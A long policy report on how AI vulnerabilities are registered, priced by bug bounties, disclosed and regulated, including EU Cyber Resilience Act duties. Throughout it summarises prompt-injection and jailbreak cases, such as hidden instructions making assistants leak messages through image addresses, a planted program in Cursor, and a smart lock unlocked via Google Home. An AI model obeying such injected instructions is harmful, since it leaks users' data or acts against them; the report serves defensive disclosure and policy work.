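Several public registers collect AI flaws and incidents from many sources, and each covers a different part of the problem. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a March 2026 review by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, found that the AI Vulnerability Database displayed only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. The database focuses on problems that arise during model development and does not currently cover products in use. One entry describes a model that gave different results for the same neutral sentence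 depending on the country it mentioned.

The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports. It covers harm of every kind, from fatal car crashes to wrongful arrests. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all its entries had basic facts such as the date and the people harmed, but that contributors were inconsistent in filling in the optional fields, including the cause of the failure. The database lists the Copilot audit-log flaw as incident 1218. Its only report on the incident is a copy of Korman's article, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* (2025), without which the incident would probably not be listed.

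*The Agent Incident Registry* is probably the most useful register for AI assistants and coding tools, and it is the newest. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including CVE records, vendors' advisories, researchers' blogs and court documents. They merged duplicates and kept only events with a source they could open and quote, which left 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. They separated cases in which someone was harmed from those in which a finder only showed that harm was possible.

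| How the event became known | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by a finder or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm from disclosed flaws may be more common than the third row suggests. Finders normally test attacks on their own accounts and report what they did there. They can't see whether someone else used the same flaw against other customers. The vendor may be able to find out from its logs, but if it publishes nothing, the flaw stays in the register as a demonstration. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures to estimate how often agents fail or how risky they are to use.

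The register also depends heavily on a few people. In the 336 records where a generative AI system itself took the harmful action, 24% involved real harm. Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of those records, and excluding them raises the share involving real harm to 31%. The register contains nothing about flaws that a vendor found and fixed on its own servers without telling anyone, and Kumar and colleagues cannot estimate how many there are.

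## Why would a company leave a known flaw open?

A company can save money by leaving a known flaw open, even when its users stand to lose more than it saves. Repairing the flaw takes engineers away from other work and may mean switching off a feature that customers like. Leaving it open risks an attack, but much of the harm from an attack falls on users.

Vendors seldom discuss this trade-off in public. GitHub came close when it wrote, in a bounty policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Google has to make similar estimates when it sets rewards for reports. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which it has since replaced, the reward for an AI flaw depended on the impact and probability of an attack and on the type of target.

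### When delay pays for the vendor but not for users

Suppose hidden instructions can make an email assistant leak messages through its image previews. The vendor plans to rebuild the previews in six months, which will close the leak at no extra cost. To close it today, the vendor would have to switch previews off until then, which would cost $200,000 in lost subscriptions and $100,000 in extra engineering, so waiting saves $300,000.

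If an attacker uses the flaw during those six months, 20,000 users will lose $1,000 each, or $20 million in all. The vendor will have to compensate them for a tenth of that, $2 million. These numbers are all invented. The expected losses in the table are the losses from an attack multiplied by the chance of one.

| Chance of an attack within six months | Vendor's expected loss from waiting | Users' expected loss from waiting | Cheaper for the vendor | Cheaper overall |
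|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $180,000 | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | $100,000 | $900,000 | Wait | Fix now |
| 20% | $400,000 | $3.6 million | Fix now | Fix now |

A vendor gains from repairing a flaw immediately only if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of an attack, *s* is the vendor's share of the harm, *H* is the total harm and *C* is the saving from waiting. If the vendor bears 10% of the harm and waiting saves 1.5% of *H*, the chance of an attack must be above 15%. For the vendor and users together, an immediate repair is cheaper once *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which happens above 1.5%. Between those two figures, the vendor saves money by waiting, but the expected harm to the vendor and users together is greater than that saving.

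The example leaves out the value of previews to users. If six months of previews were worth more than $900,000 to them, they too would prefer to wait when the chance of attack is 5%. The example also assumes that the repair fully fixes the flaw. If the vendor could only add a filter that cost the same and stopped half of attacks, both thresholds would double. Vendors therefore have less reason to hurry when they can only add training or filtering, as with many prompt injections.

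The vendor may bear well under a tenth of the harm. People whose messages leak may never find out, or may be unable to tell which product was responsible. Some victims aren't customers, such as people who wrote the emails in a user's mailbox. A vendor can also reduce its share by assigning responsibility to users, as GitHub does for prompt injection in content that a user chose to give an AI tool.

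Competition doesn't always push companies to fix a flaw. If every assistant has the same flaw, customers have no safer product to move to, and the first vendor to fix it by removing a popular feature may lose customers to a rival that keeps the feature. Once a rival has fixed the flaw, it is harder for a company to argue that a fix is impractical, but the company may still not act. Microsoft closed the image leak in Bing Chat in May 2023, but OpenAI didn't begin checking image addresses in ChatGPT until that December.

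Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security procedures. They compare this to the older software industry, whose approach the security researcher Ross Anderson described as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

### What the economics of disclosure adds

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this conflict of interest. A vendor chooses when to release a patch, and a "social planner" chooses how long to keep the vulnerability secret. CERT/CC, the coordinator with the 45-day deadline, is the paper's example of a body that could act as the planner. In the model, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, but the planner can get it to patch sooner by shortening the secrecy period.

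In the email example, a deadline puts pressure on the vendor because publishing the flaw would raise the chance of an attack. If that chance would rise from 5% to 20%, the vendor does better to repair the flaw before publication. But if the vendor misses the deadline, publication also exposes users. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) therefore studied the responses of attackers and vendors together.

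The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted Arora and colleagues' data on vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed ones stayed unpatched for longer than those disclosed only to the vendor. This doesn't prove that publicity slows vendors down, because finders may have kept the most dangerous vulnerabilities private and vendors may have repaired those first.

How quickly vendors patch a vulnerability seems to depend on the kind of harm it could cause. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors released patches faster for vulnerabilities that seriously threatened the secrecy or integrity of data than for those that threatened its availability.

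The central idea carries over to hosted AI products, because their vendors also bear only part of the harm. Some of the details change:

- A server-side fix reaches every user at once, so a day's delay leaves more people exposed than it would with an ordinary patch.
- The vendor can usually reverse a bad server-side fix quickly, so it has less reason to spend months testing one.
- The vendor can watch its own logs and switch off a feature if an attack begins. This makes waiting safer, provided that the vendor can recognise the attack. A stolen message in an image address may look much like ordinary traffic.
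- Users can do little to protect themselves after publication except stop using the feature. With installed software, they can sometimes change a setting or block a connection until the patch arrives.

The first two differences make an early fix more worthwhile. The third favours waiting, and the fourth makes publishing a flaw before it is fixed riskier for users.

### What bounties change

A bounty changes the finder's incentives more than the vendor's, because it gives people a reason to look for flaws and report them privately. Piao and colleagues cite research showing that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than the company would spend on in-house security work. But paying a finder doesn't make the repair cheaper. GitHub paid a bounty for the planted-program flaw in Copilot CLI without promising a date for a fix. If the rules also require the finder to stay silent until the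 vendor gives permission, a bounty can make delaying the fix less risky for the vendor.

Piao and colleagues found only 33 bounty programs that accepted AI flaws and published their prices. Twenty used the same price scale for AI flaws as for ordinary ones. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because the company classed its AI products as core assets. Four paid less, perhaps because the companies thought AI flaws were less harmful or easier to find. Even the nine that paid more offered no more for the worst AI flaws than for the worst ordinary ones.

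Rewards in Google's AI bug bounty depend heavily on what an attack achieves. Prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but Google pays for some of their consequences. The news aggregator Particle News gives the example of a hidden instruction that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home. The aggregator lists maximum rewards of $20,000 for making a leading product take a harmful action, $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, and $5,000 for helping with phishing or copying a model.

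The table shows what the four largest vendors pay for reported flaws. OpenAI's bounty figures come from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, written a few days after the launch in March 2026. The figure for its biology prize comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The Microsoft figures are the rates that its subsidiary GitHub (2026) introduced on 27 July, which don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

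| Vendor and programme | Price | Known payouts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Up to $100,000 | 417 rewards since 2023; average of $590.95 over three months |
| OpenAI, safety | Up to $7,500 | Two in the first days, averaging $500 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology jailbreak (closed in June 2026) | $25,000 for the first complete success | Not given |
| Google, AI products | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Over $430,000 in total before October 2025 |
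| Microsoft (GitHub), public | $250 low, $2,000 medium, $5,000 high, $10,000 critical | $500 for Guan's Copilot Agent attack, under earlier prices |
| Microsoft (GitHub), by invitation | $1,000 low, $7,500 medium, $20,000 high, $30,000 or more critical | Not given |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks (2025) | Up to $25,000 | Not given |
| Anthropic, coding tools | Not given | $100 for Guan's attack on the review tool |

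The maximum reward is a poor guide to what most finders earn. OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later, its recent average reward was less than 1% of that maximum. Fortune (2023) reported that when the programme opened in 2023, most rewards were between $200 and $300, and one payment of $6,500 helped raise the average to $1,287.50. These averages include ordinary website bugs, so they may not reflect what OpenAI pays for a prompt injection.

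The number of rewards has grown faster than their average size. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek, and rewarded about as many again in the following year. The higher maximum reward may have attracted more people to look for flaws, but AI tools were also making flaws easier to find.

Suppose a finder spends 20 hours on a flaw, including writing the report and answering the vendor's later questions. OpenAI's average reward would then pay about $30 an hour. If the vendor accepts only one in four reports, the finder would earn just over $7 an hour. Some cases take far more work, especially if the first repair fails, as it did for Tenable. But a high-severity flaw that takes 20 hours would earn $1,000 an hour in GitHub's invitation-only programme.

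GitHub offers faster responses and higher rewards, by invitation, to finders who have reported at least one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low. The system favours experienced specialists, and a newcomer who finds the same flaw receives less for it.

### Too many reports

AI has made vulnerability reports much easier to write than to check. Reviewers for the bug bounty for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to confirm more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, but by 2025 the share had fallen below 5%, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). Reviewers then had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real vulnerability.

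Duplicate reports add to the work, and Anthropic has noted that different models increasingly find the same bugs. A bounty usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, but staff still have to read the later reports and work out that they describe the same problem.

In March 2026, Google warned about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as Go and Angular. Google said the vast majority of automated reports were invalid and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause doesn't apply to reports about Gemini.

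GitHub kept its bounty open but made it stricter. Finders must now send a working demonstration of real harm, and those without a good record on HackerOne can send at most four reports at first. If a low-risk report leads to a small improvement, the finder gets GitHub merchandise instead of money. GitHub allows finders to use AI if they check the results themselves.

Requiring a demonstration moves some of the work from the company's reviewers to the finder. This is reasonable when a tool can produce dozens of unchecked reports in an afternoon. For a prompt injection, though, the finder may need many attempts to get a reliable demonstration, and may still earn nothing.

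Stricter limits can also delay real findings. In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports a finder can have open at once and imposed a 30-day wait on anyone who reaches the limit. Bynario, a seven-person security firm in Milan, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. Apple's system accepted five reports from the firm in 2026 and then refused more, according to 凤凰网's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story. One of the reports Bynario could not submit described a way to take complete control of a Mac. TechSpot put the black-market value of that method at up to $200,000.

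Apple lets finders request a higher limit at any time, and it has since contacted Bynario. The case shows that a quota can delay a serious report, but not how often this happens. GitHub also says its queue is growing. Yet Lbath and colleagues found little change in fix times for ordinary software in 2026. Their measurements would miss a delay like Bynario's because they start only when the vendor or a coordinator receives the report.

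Reports from outsiders also compete with the flaws a company finds itself. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company can do that much repair work when it makes security a priority, but with so many issues to fix, one more report could easily wait behind thousands of others.

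### What finders gain

Few bounties would pay for months of investigation, so many finders rely on other income. Academics can publish papers, and independent specialists build a reputation that brings them work. Security firms can use a striking discovery to advertise their products. PromptArmor, OX Security and Bynario all sell security products, and the story about Apple's quota was good publicity for Bynario.

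A finder with something to sell has an incentive to choose a famous product, give the flaw a memorable name and describe the risk as broadly as possible. For example, OX Security put the download count for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in the title of its write-up, though that count can overstate the risk.

In a more recent case that also concerned MCP, a firm called Alt Security gave *Newsweek* its findings days after Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026. The headline named Anthropic, but the flaws were in software that others, including Amazon Web Services, had built on MCP. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems (Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*).

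The article also reported that fixes existed for the five vulnerabilities Alt Security had publicly identified, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately still had none. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or Alt Security may have named those vulnerabilities only because fixes already existed.

AI vendors also have commercial motives when they publish security research. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* describes their reports on criminal misuse of their models as marketing, but still useful. A finder's commercial interest is a good reason to question the estimated number of victims, but less reason to doubt that the flaw exists, because others can test for it. Mindgard sells AI security, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw in Cursor, but HackerOne also reproduced the flaw.

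## When should a finder publish, and does publishing bring a fix?

A finder who has reported a flaw still has to decide when to publish it and how much to reveal. Publishing warns users and puts pressure on the vendor, but it also shows attackers where to look. People who disagree about timing usually disagree about whether attackers already know about the flaw, whether the vendor will fix it without pressure, and whether users can act on the warning.

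### Four answers

Vendors generally prefer finders to wait for the fix before publishing. Waiting is right if no attacker has found the flaw, publishing would reveal it to them, and the vendor is working on a fix. The last condition is hard for a finder to check. OpenAI had marked the ChatGPT image leak "won't fix" and Notion had closed the report it received as "not applicable", so a finder who waited for either company would have been waiting for a fix it had not planned.

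Supporters of a deadline argue that vendors work faster when they have one, and that attackers may find the flaw while the finder waits. But if the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes a flaw that still works, which exposes users who had no part in the delay. Extensions can help, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, lets a vendor that is making progress ask for 14 more days. But a finder who keeps granting extensions is again waiting for the fix before publishing.

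Publishing at once makes sense if users can protect themselves. Mindgard gave this reason for publishing the Cursor flaw, although it had first waited seven months. A developer who read the report could turn on Workspace Trust or stop opening strangers' projects. However, most users of a popular product will never see such a report, while attackers have good reason to look for it. Publishing at once also gives the vendor no time to fix the flaw before attackers can learn of it, even if the fix could be made in a day.

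In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury (2025) of Zenity argues that finders should share successful prompt injections openly, as the security industry does with malware, instead of reporting them privately. He starts from the premise that prompt injection can't be fixed. If a vendor blocks the reported wording, he says, another will work, often the same day. Calling the flaw "fixed" then does harm, in his view, because customers relax while the agent is still easy to hijack. He also thinks customers need to see vivid examples of what can go wrong to decide how much power to give an agent.

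The comparison with malware is weaker than it looks. As Bargury notes, defenders usually share a malicious file's hash, which identifies the file but can't infect anyone. Publishing an injection gives readers the attack. It also helps defenders less, because an antivirus program can block every copy of a known file, but an attacker can keep rewording an injection.

A more serious objection is that many successful injections expose something the vendor can repair, such as the Copilot preview that loaded outside fonts. Bargury accepts disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, so he might well accept it for the font flaw. But when an injection first works, the finder often doesn't know whether it has exposed an architectural mistake.

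### What suits each kind of flaw

A deadline works well for a conventional bug with a complete fix, such as the faulty path check in Anthropic's folder connector. The finder can confirm that the bug is gone, and publishing the details after that helps other developers avoid the same mistake.

A model's weakness to prompt injection has no point at which it is fully fixed, so a finder who waits for a fix before publishing could wait forever. The finder can split the report instead. If the application let data out through an image address or skipped a permission check, the finder should report that flaw to the vendor privately and set a deadline. It is already public that models sometimes obey instructions in strangers' text, and vendors publish their own test results on it. The finder can therefore publish the attack's success rate against a named version immediately, and keep its exact wording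 private until the vendor has fixed the flaw in the application.

A jailbreak that releases dangerous content, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, mostly endangers people who don't use the product, and no one can protect themselves by changing a setting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks. The case for keeping the working prompt secret is therefore strong, and it may remain so after the fix if the same prompt works on other models. The case for hiding the jailbreak's existence is much weaker, because governments and customers need to know how often a company's safeguards fail.

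### Secrecy in jailbreak programmes

The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025) considers how far ordinary disclosure practice can work for jailbreaks, which it calls safeguard bypasses. It gives the views of the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), both British government bodies. The two bodies broadly welcomed programmes that invite outsiders to look for bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

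The suggested principles for two kinds of programme, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, build on the NCSC's existing toolkit for vulnerability disclosure. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer should have mature processes for managing security and handling reports before starting either programme, or it may mishandle the bypasses it receives. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, which received only an automated reply, is an example of what the principles are meant to prevent. Developers don't have to follow them.

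Bounty programmes for biological jailbreaks are much more secretive than ordinary ones. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. Finders may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even a repaired one, and the same rule covers the test questions, the models they tested, how the safeguards work and who else takes part. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In the previous round, it put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement.

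Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept temporary secrecy but object that these rules have no end date. They think open-ended secrecy protects the companies' reputations more than the public. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in their article why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some finders refuse to sign and post their jailbreaks on X instead, which is worse for everyone.

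Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe a jailbreak in general terms, either after a fix or after a set period. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreak reports and alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The clearing house would set a limited period of secrecy and later publish how long each developer took to respond. It would also hold a large store of working jailbreaks, at least for a time, which is a risk. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no copies of reports.

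Anthropic's more open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks shows that a company can run a jailbreak programme without a non-disclosure agreement. Stricter rules about the prompts and answers could be justified for biological weapons, because nobody can withdraw the instructions once a model has given them, whereas developers can still patch software that a jailbroken model has helped someone attack. But this difference doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to say, a year after a repair, that a jailbreak once worked.

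### Does publishing bring a fix?

In several of the cases described earlier, a vendor changed its product around the time a finder published or was about to publish.

| Case | First report | Publication | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, image leak | 9 April 2023 | 14 April 2023; live demonstration in December | Began checking addresses in the web version days after the demonstration |
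| ChatGPT, gaps in that check | October 2024 | August 2025 | Stopped the published attacks around August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, prompts that run from a link | 15 April 2025 | Planned for 14 July 2025 | Announced a fix on 11 July, the day after Tenable's reminder |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | Fixed it on 8 January |
| Cursor editor, planted program | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 | Replied publicly on 15 July; fixed it on 13 July or in August |

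Notion is the clearest case of publication bringing a fix. The company rejected the report nine days before publication and fixed the flaw the day after publication, and it is hard to think of another reason for such a quick reversal. Publication very probably also brought Cursor's public reply, which followed months of silence, but its effect on the fix is less certain. A Cursor spokesperson said the flaw was fixed the day before publication. If so, the article itself can't have caused the fix, though journalists' questions or the knowledge that an article was coming could have.

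The order of events can mislead in other cases too. OpenAI knew Tenable's publication date in advance and had been working on a second repair for weeks. It might have finished in early July anyway. Finders also time their articles to fit the vendor's plans, as Korman did when Microsoft told him he could write about the audit log a day after the fix. In both cases, the fix and the article come close together even if the article didn't cause the fix.

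A list of vendors that changed something also leaves out those that didn't. The ChatGPT image leak was public for eight months before OpenAI began checking addresses. Bargury disclosed the gap in Copilot's audit log about a year before Microsoft fixed it. Anthropic left the command-running part of MCP unchanged after OX Security's widely reported article. Publicity seems most effective when the flaw is easy to fix and the vendor has misjudged or neglected the report, as at Notion. It seems less effective when the vendor has considered the report and disagrees, or when a fix would require removing a feature.

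A fairer test would compare similar reports to the same vendors under different deadlines. Project Zero will soon allow something close to this comparison. It will give vendors 90 days for a flaw it reports on 1 February 2027 and 60 days for one it reports a day later. If fix times drop sharply for the later reports, the shorter deadline is the likely reason. But vendors might fix those flaws faster by neglecting reports from other people, so the test would also have to include those reports.

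### Publishing the flaw without the attack

A finder can choose partial disclosure, which means explaining the flaw publicly but withholding the payload, the exact text or code that carries out the attack. Rehberger did this in August 2025 when he described the gaps in ChatGPT's address check but left out the wording of his injection.

Project Zero reveals even less at first. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, giving only the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It is mainly for companies that build the vendor's product into their own, because they sometimes have to add a fix themselves before their users are safe. Many AI applications depend on another company's model in the same way, so their makers could use such an alert. Willis concedes that the announcement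 may bring only unwelcome attention to a vendor whose product no other company builds on.

Withholding the payload gives more protection when the payload is hard to recreate. Once people know that a chat window loads images from any address, many could write a hidden instruction to exploit it. A universal jailbreak is much harder to recreate from a general description, because most of the effort lies in finding the wording.

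Withholding the payload also hurts defenders. Customers can't test whether they are exposed, and outsiders can't check the claims of a finder who may have security products to sell. A third party can help verify such claims, as HackerOne did when it reproduced Mindgard's attack on Cursor.

### Should faster AI tools mean shorter deadlines?

Anthropic's old 90-day limit was based on the assumption that two researchers were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, 凤凰网 reports. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%. If the yearly rate were ten times as high, the chance would be about 19% within 90 days and 7% within 30.

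Nobody in these debates has published a comparable estimate for 2026, but people who receive or send many reports describe a large change. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes a message in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposes that developers treat any security bug found by AI as public. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now includes that rule. The kernel's security team explains that several researchers keep finding the same bugs with AI, often on the same day. It asks finders to report these bugs openly but to share the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, only if a maintainer wants it.

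A secret is hard to keep when several groups share it, as a recent case shows. In August 2026, researchers at the firm Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that more than 70% of websites use, by some estimates. The researchers were taking part in an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready. Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

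The Hacker News reported that details leaked on 20 October, a day before the patches came out and two days before the planned disclosure. Chainguard, a software company, had also released fixes early. Barnes (2026) disputes the chief executive's defence that attacks had already begun, in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. But Lbath and colleagues, citing research from Amazon, record attempted attacks before the agreed date. A week after the patches came out, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

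Attacks in general have not sped up in the same way, at least in public records. Lbath and colleagues studied vulnerabilities that entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record. The median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and each year 24% to 30% were listed on or before the day of the record. Public attack code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, up from one or two days in 2020 to 2025.

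According to Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimates that the first known attack came an average of seven days before the patch. Most of the drop happened before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't explain it.

AI has already done much more in demonstrations than these records suggest. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned public patches for web browsers into working attacks within hours, and GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, did something similar with six versions of Firefox. Lbath and colleagues think attackers may not be using such tools widely yet, or may be using them in ways the catalogue misses. The catalogue also measures time from publication, so it can't show how often attackers find a flaw while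 the vendor is still privately working on a fix, which is the risk that a shorter deadline is supposed to reduce.

Google and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details of a flaw. Owen (2026) explains in *What Project Zero's new disclosure clock means for you* that Google's Project Zero has dropped its 30-day delay and will also stop making the publication date depend on whether a fix exists. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, writes that her team has so many reports that agreeing with vendors on what counts as fixed is becoming unmanageable. Anthropic will still normally wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, so that users have time to install it. Attacks in the public records are no faster than before, so that delay may still stop some less capable attackers. Publishing without the delay, as Project Zero does, gives defenders the details sooner.

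Vendors may not be able to keep up with the new deadlines. Of the eight AI fixes timed earlier, three met a 90-day deadline and only one would have met a 30-day one. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are in an even harder position, and have fixed very few of the flaws Anthropic reported to them directly. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and it leaves room to negotiate over critical infrastructure. But it will also turn to an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, half the previous limit. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws that are still unfixed 30 days after their original 90-day deadline, 凤凰网 reports. Maintainers will probably not have had time to look at some of these.

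Short deadlines suit hosted AI products better than most software. Attackers usually can't study a repair made on OpenAI's or Microsoft's computers, and users don't have to install it, so a finder has little reason to hold back the details once the repair works in every version of the product. Before the repair, there is a serious risk that someone else will find the flaw, because writing a prompt injection takes no special tools. In April 2023, long before AI could find such flaws by itself, Samoilenko's version of the ChatGPT image leak was public five days after Rehberger reported his own.

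## What does the law require of vendors, and does it protect finders?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that gives vendors a fixed number of days to repair a flaw. The EU now makes vendors report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and from December 2027 it will require them to fix vulnerabilities "without delay". The US relies mostly on general consumer-protection law. Finders have some protection from prosecution and lawsuits, but much of it depends on policies and promises that prosecutors or companies could withdraw.

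### The EU's duty to report attacks

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and some of the remote services they need. Its reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The duty applies to manufacturers, including any company that markets software under its own name, even for free. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that it also applies to companies based outside the EU that sell there. Organisations that support open-source projects must report too, to the extent that they are involved in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

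A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It also has to report severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its software updates. Reports go through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) writes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the site was live by mid-September. Each report normally reaches both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually the one in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions.

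| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The 14-day deadline for the final report starts when a fix or mitigation is available, so it doesn't limit how long the repair takes. A CSIRT can ask for progress reports in the meantime.

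The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the exploited vulnerability and anything they can do to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the CSIRT may do so instead. The vendor therefore has a legal duty to inform users about exploited flaws, where before it could choose whether to publish an advisory.

A vendor can report only the attacks it knows about, so it won't report a prompt injection attack that it fails to recognise in its traffic. A customer's complaint or a news story can trigger the reporting deadline, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, but the CRA doesn't require companies to search their past records for attacks.

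A finder's report alone doesn't trigger the CRA's notification duty. The CRA's introductory text says that notification should not be mandatory for vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of CoSnitch, a Copilot leak, so it would not have had to report it even under the CRA.

Finders and vendors can still report an unexploited vulnerability to a CSIRT voluntarily, though the CSIRT may handle mandatory reports first. CSIRTs usually share what they receive with their counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Because sharing details of an unfixed flaw is risky, a CSIRT can delay doing so in exceptional circumstances, such as during coordinated disclosure. The European Commission adopted a supplementary regulation on such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act*.

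There is little evidence yet about the system's effects because it is new. The German government found in its first review that the reporting process was working, but that there were still problems with testing bodies and capacity, as heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported on 1 December.

### What vendors must do from December 2027

Most of the CRA takes effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to do the following, among other things:

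- publish and follow a policy on coordinated disclosure, with a contact address for reports;
- give users a point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools;
- fix vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk;
- publish a description of each fixed vulnerability, including its severity and what users should do;
- keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

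A manufacturer must publish details of a flaw once a "security update" is available, but may delay until users have had a chance to install it. It is less clear how this applies to a server-side fix, which users don't install.

The rules would weaken some of the reasons vendors have given for declining reports. Cursor, for example, said customers were responsible for the projects they opened, but the CRA requires manufacturers to assess the risks of any "reasonably foreseeable use", which would probably include opening a stranger's project. A company could still refuse to pay for such a report, but it would be hard to justify leaving a serious flaw unfixed because the report fell outside its bounty program.

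Another requirement, that products reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", is harder to apply to AI. These are vulnerabilities that an attacker could use under practical conditions. Vendors' own tests show that prompt injections sometimes succeed, so the requirement, read literally, might keep every AI agent off the market. But it applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, which leaves some room for judgement. Under a sensible reading, a vendor could sell a model that is still somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection if the application limits the harm, but would have to close a known exfiltration channel. Regulators or courts may interpret the requirement differently.

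The new requirements apply to products already on the market before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that. A routine security update usually doesn't count as a substantial modification. An update that changes how data flows or adds a new outside connection might, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. AI assistants often get updates like this, so many of them could come under the full rules soon after that date.

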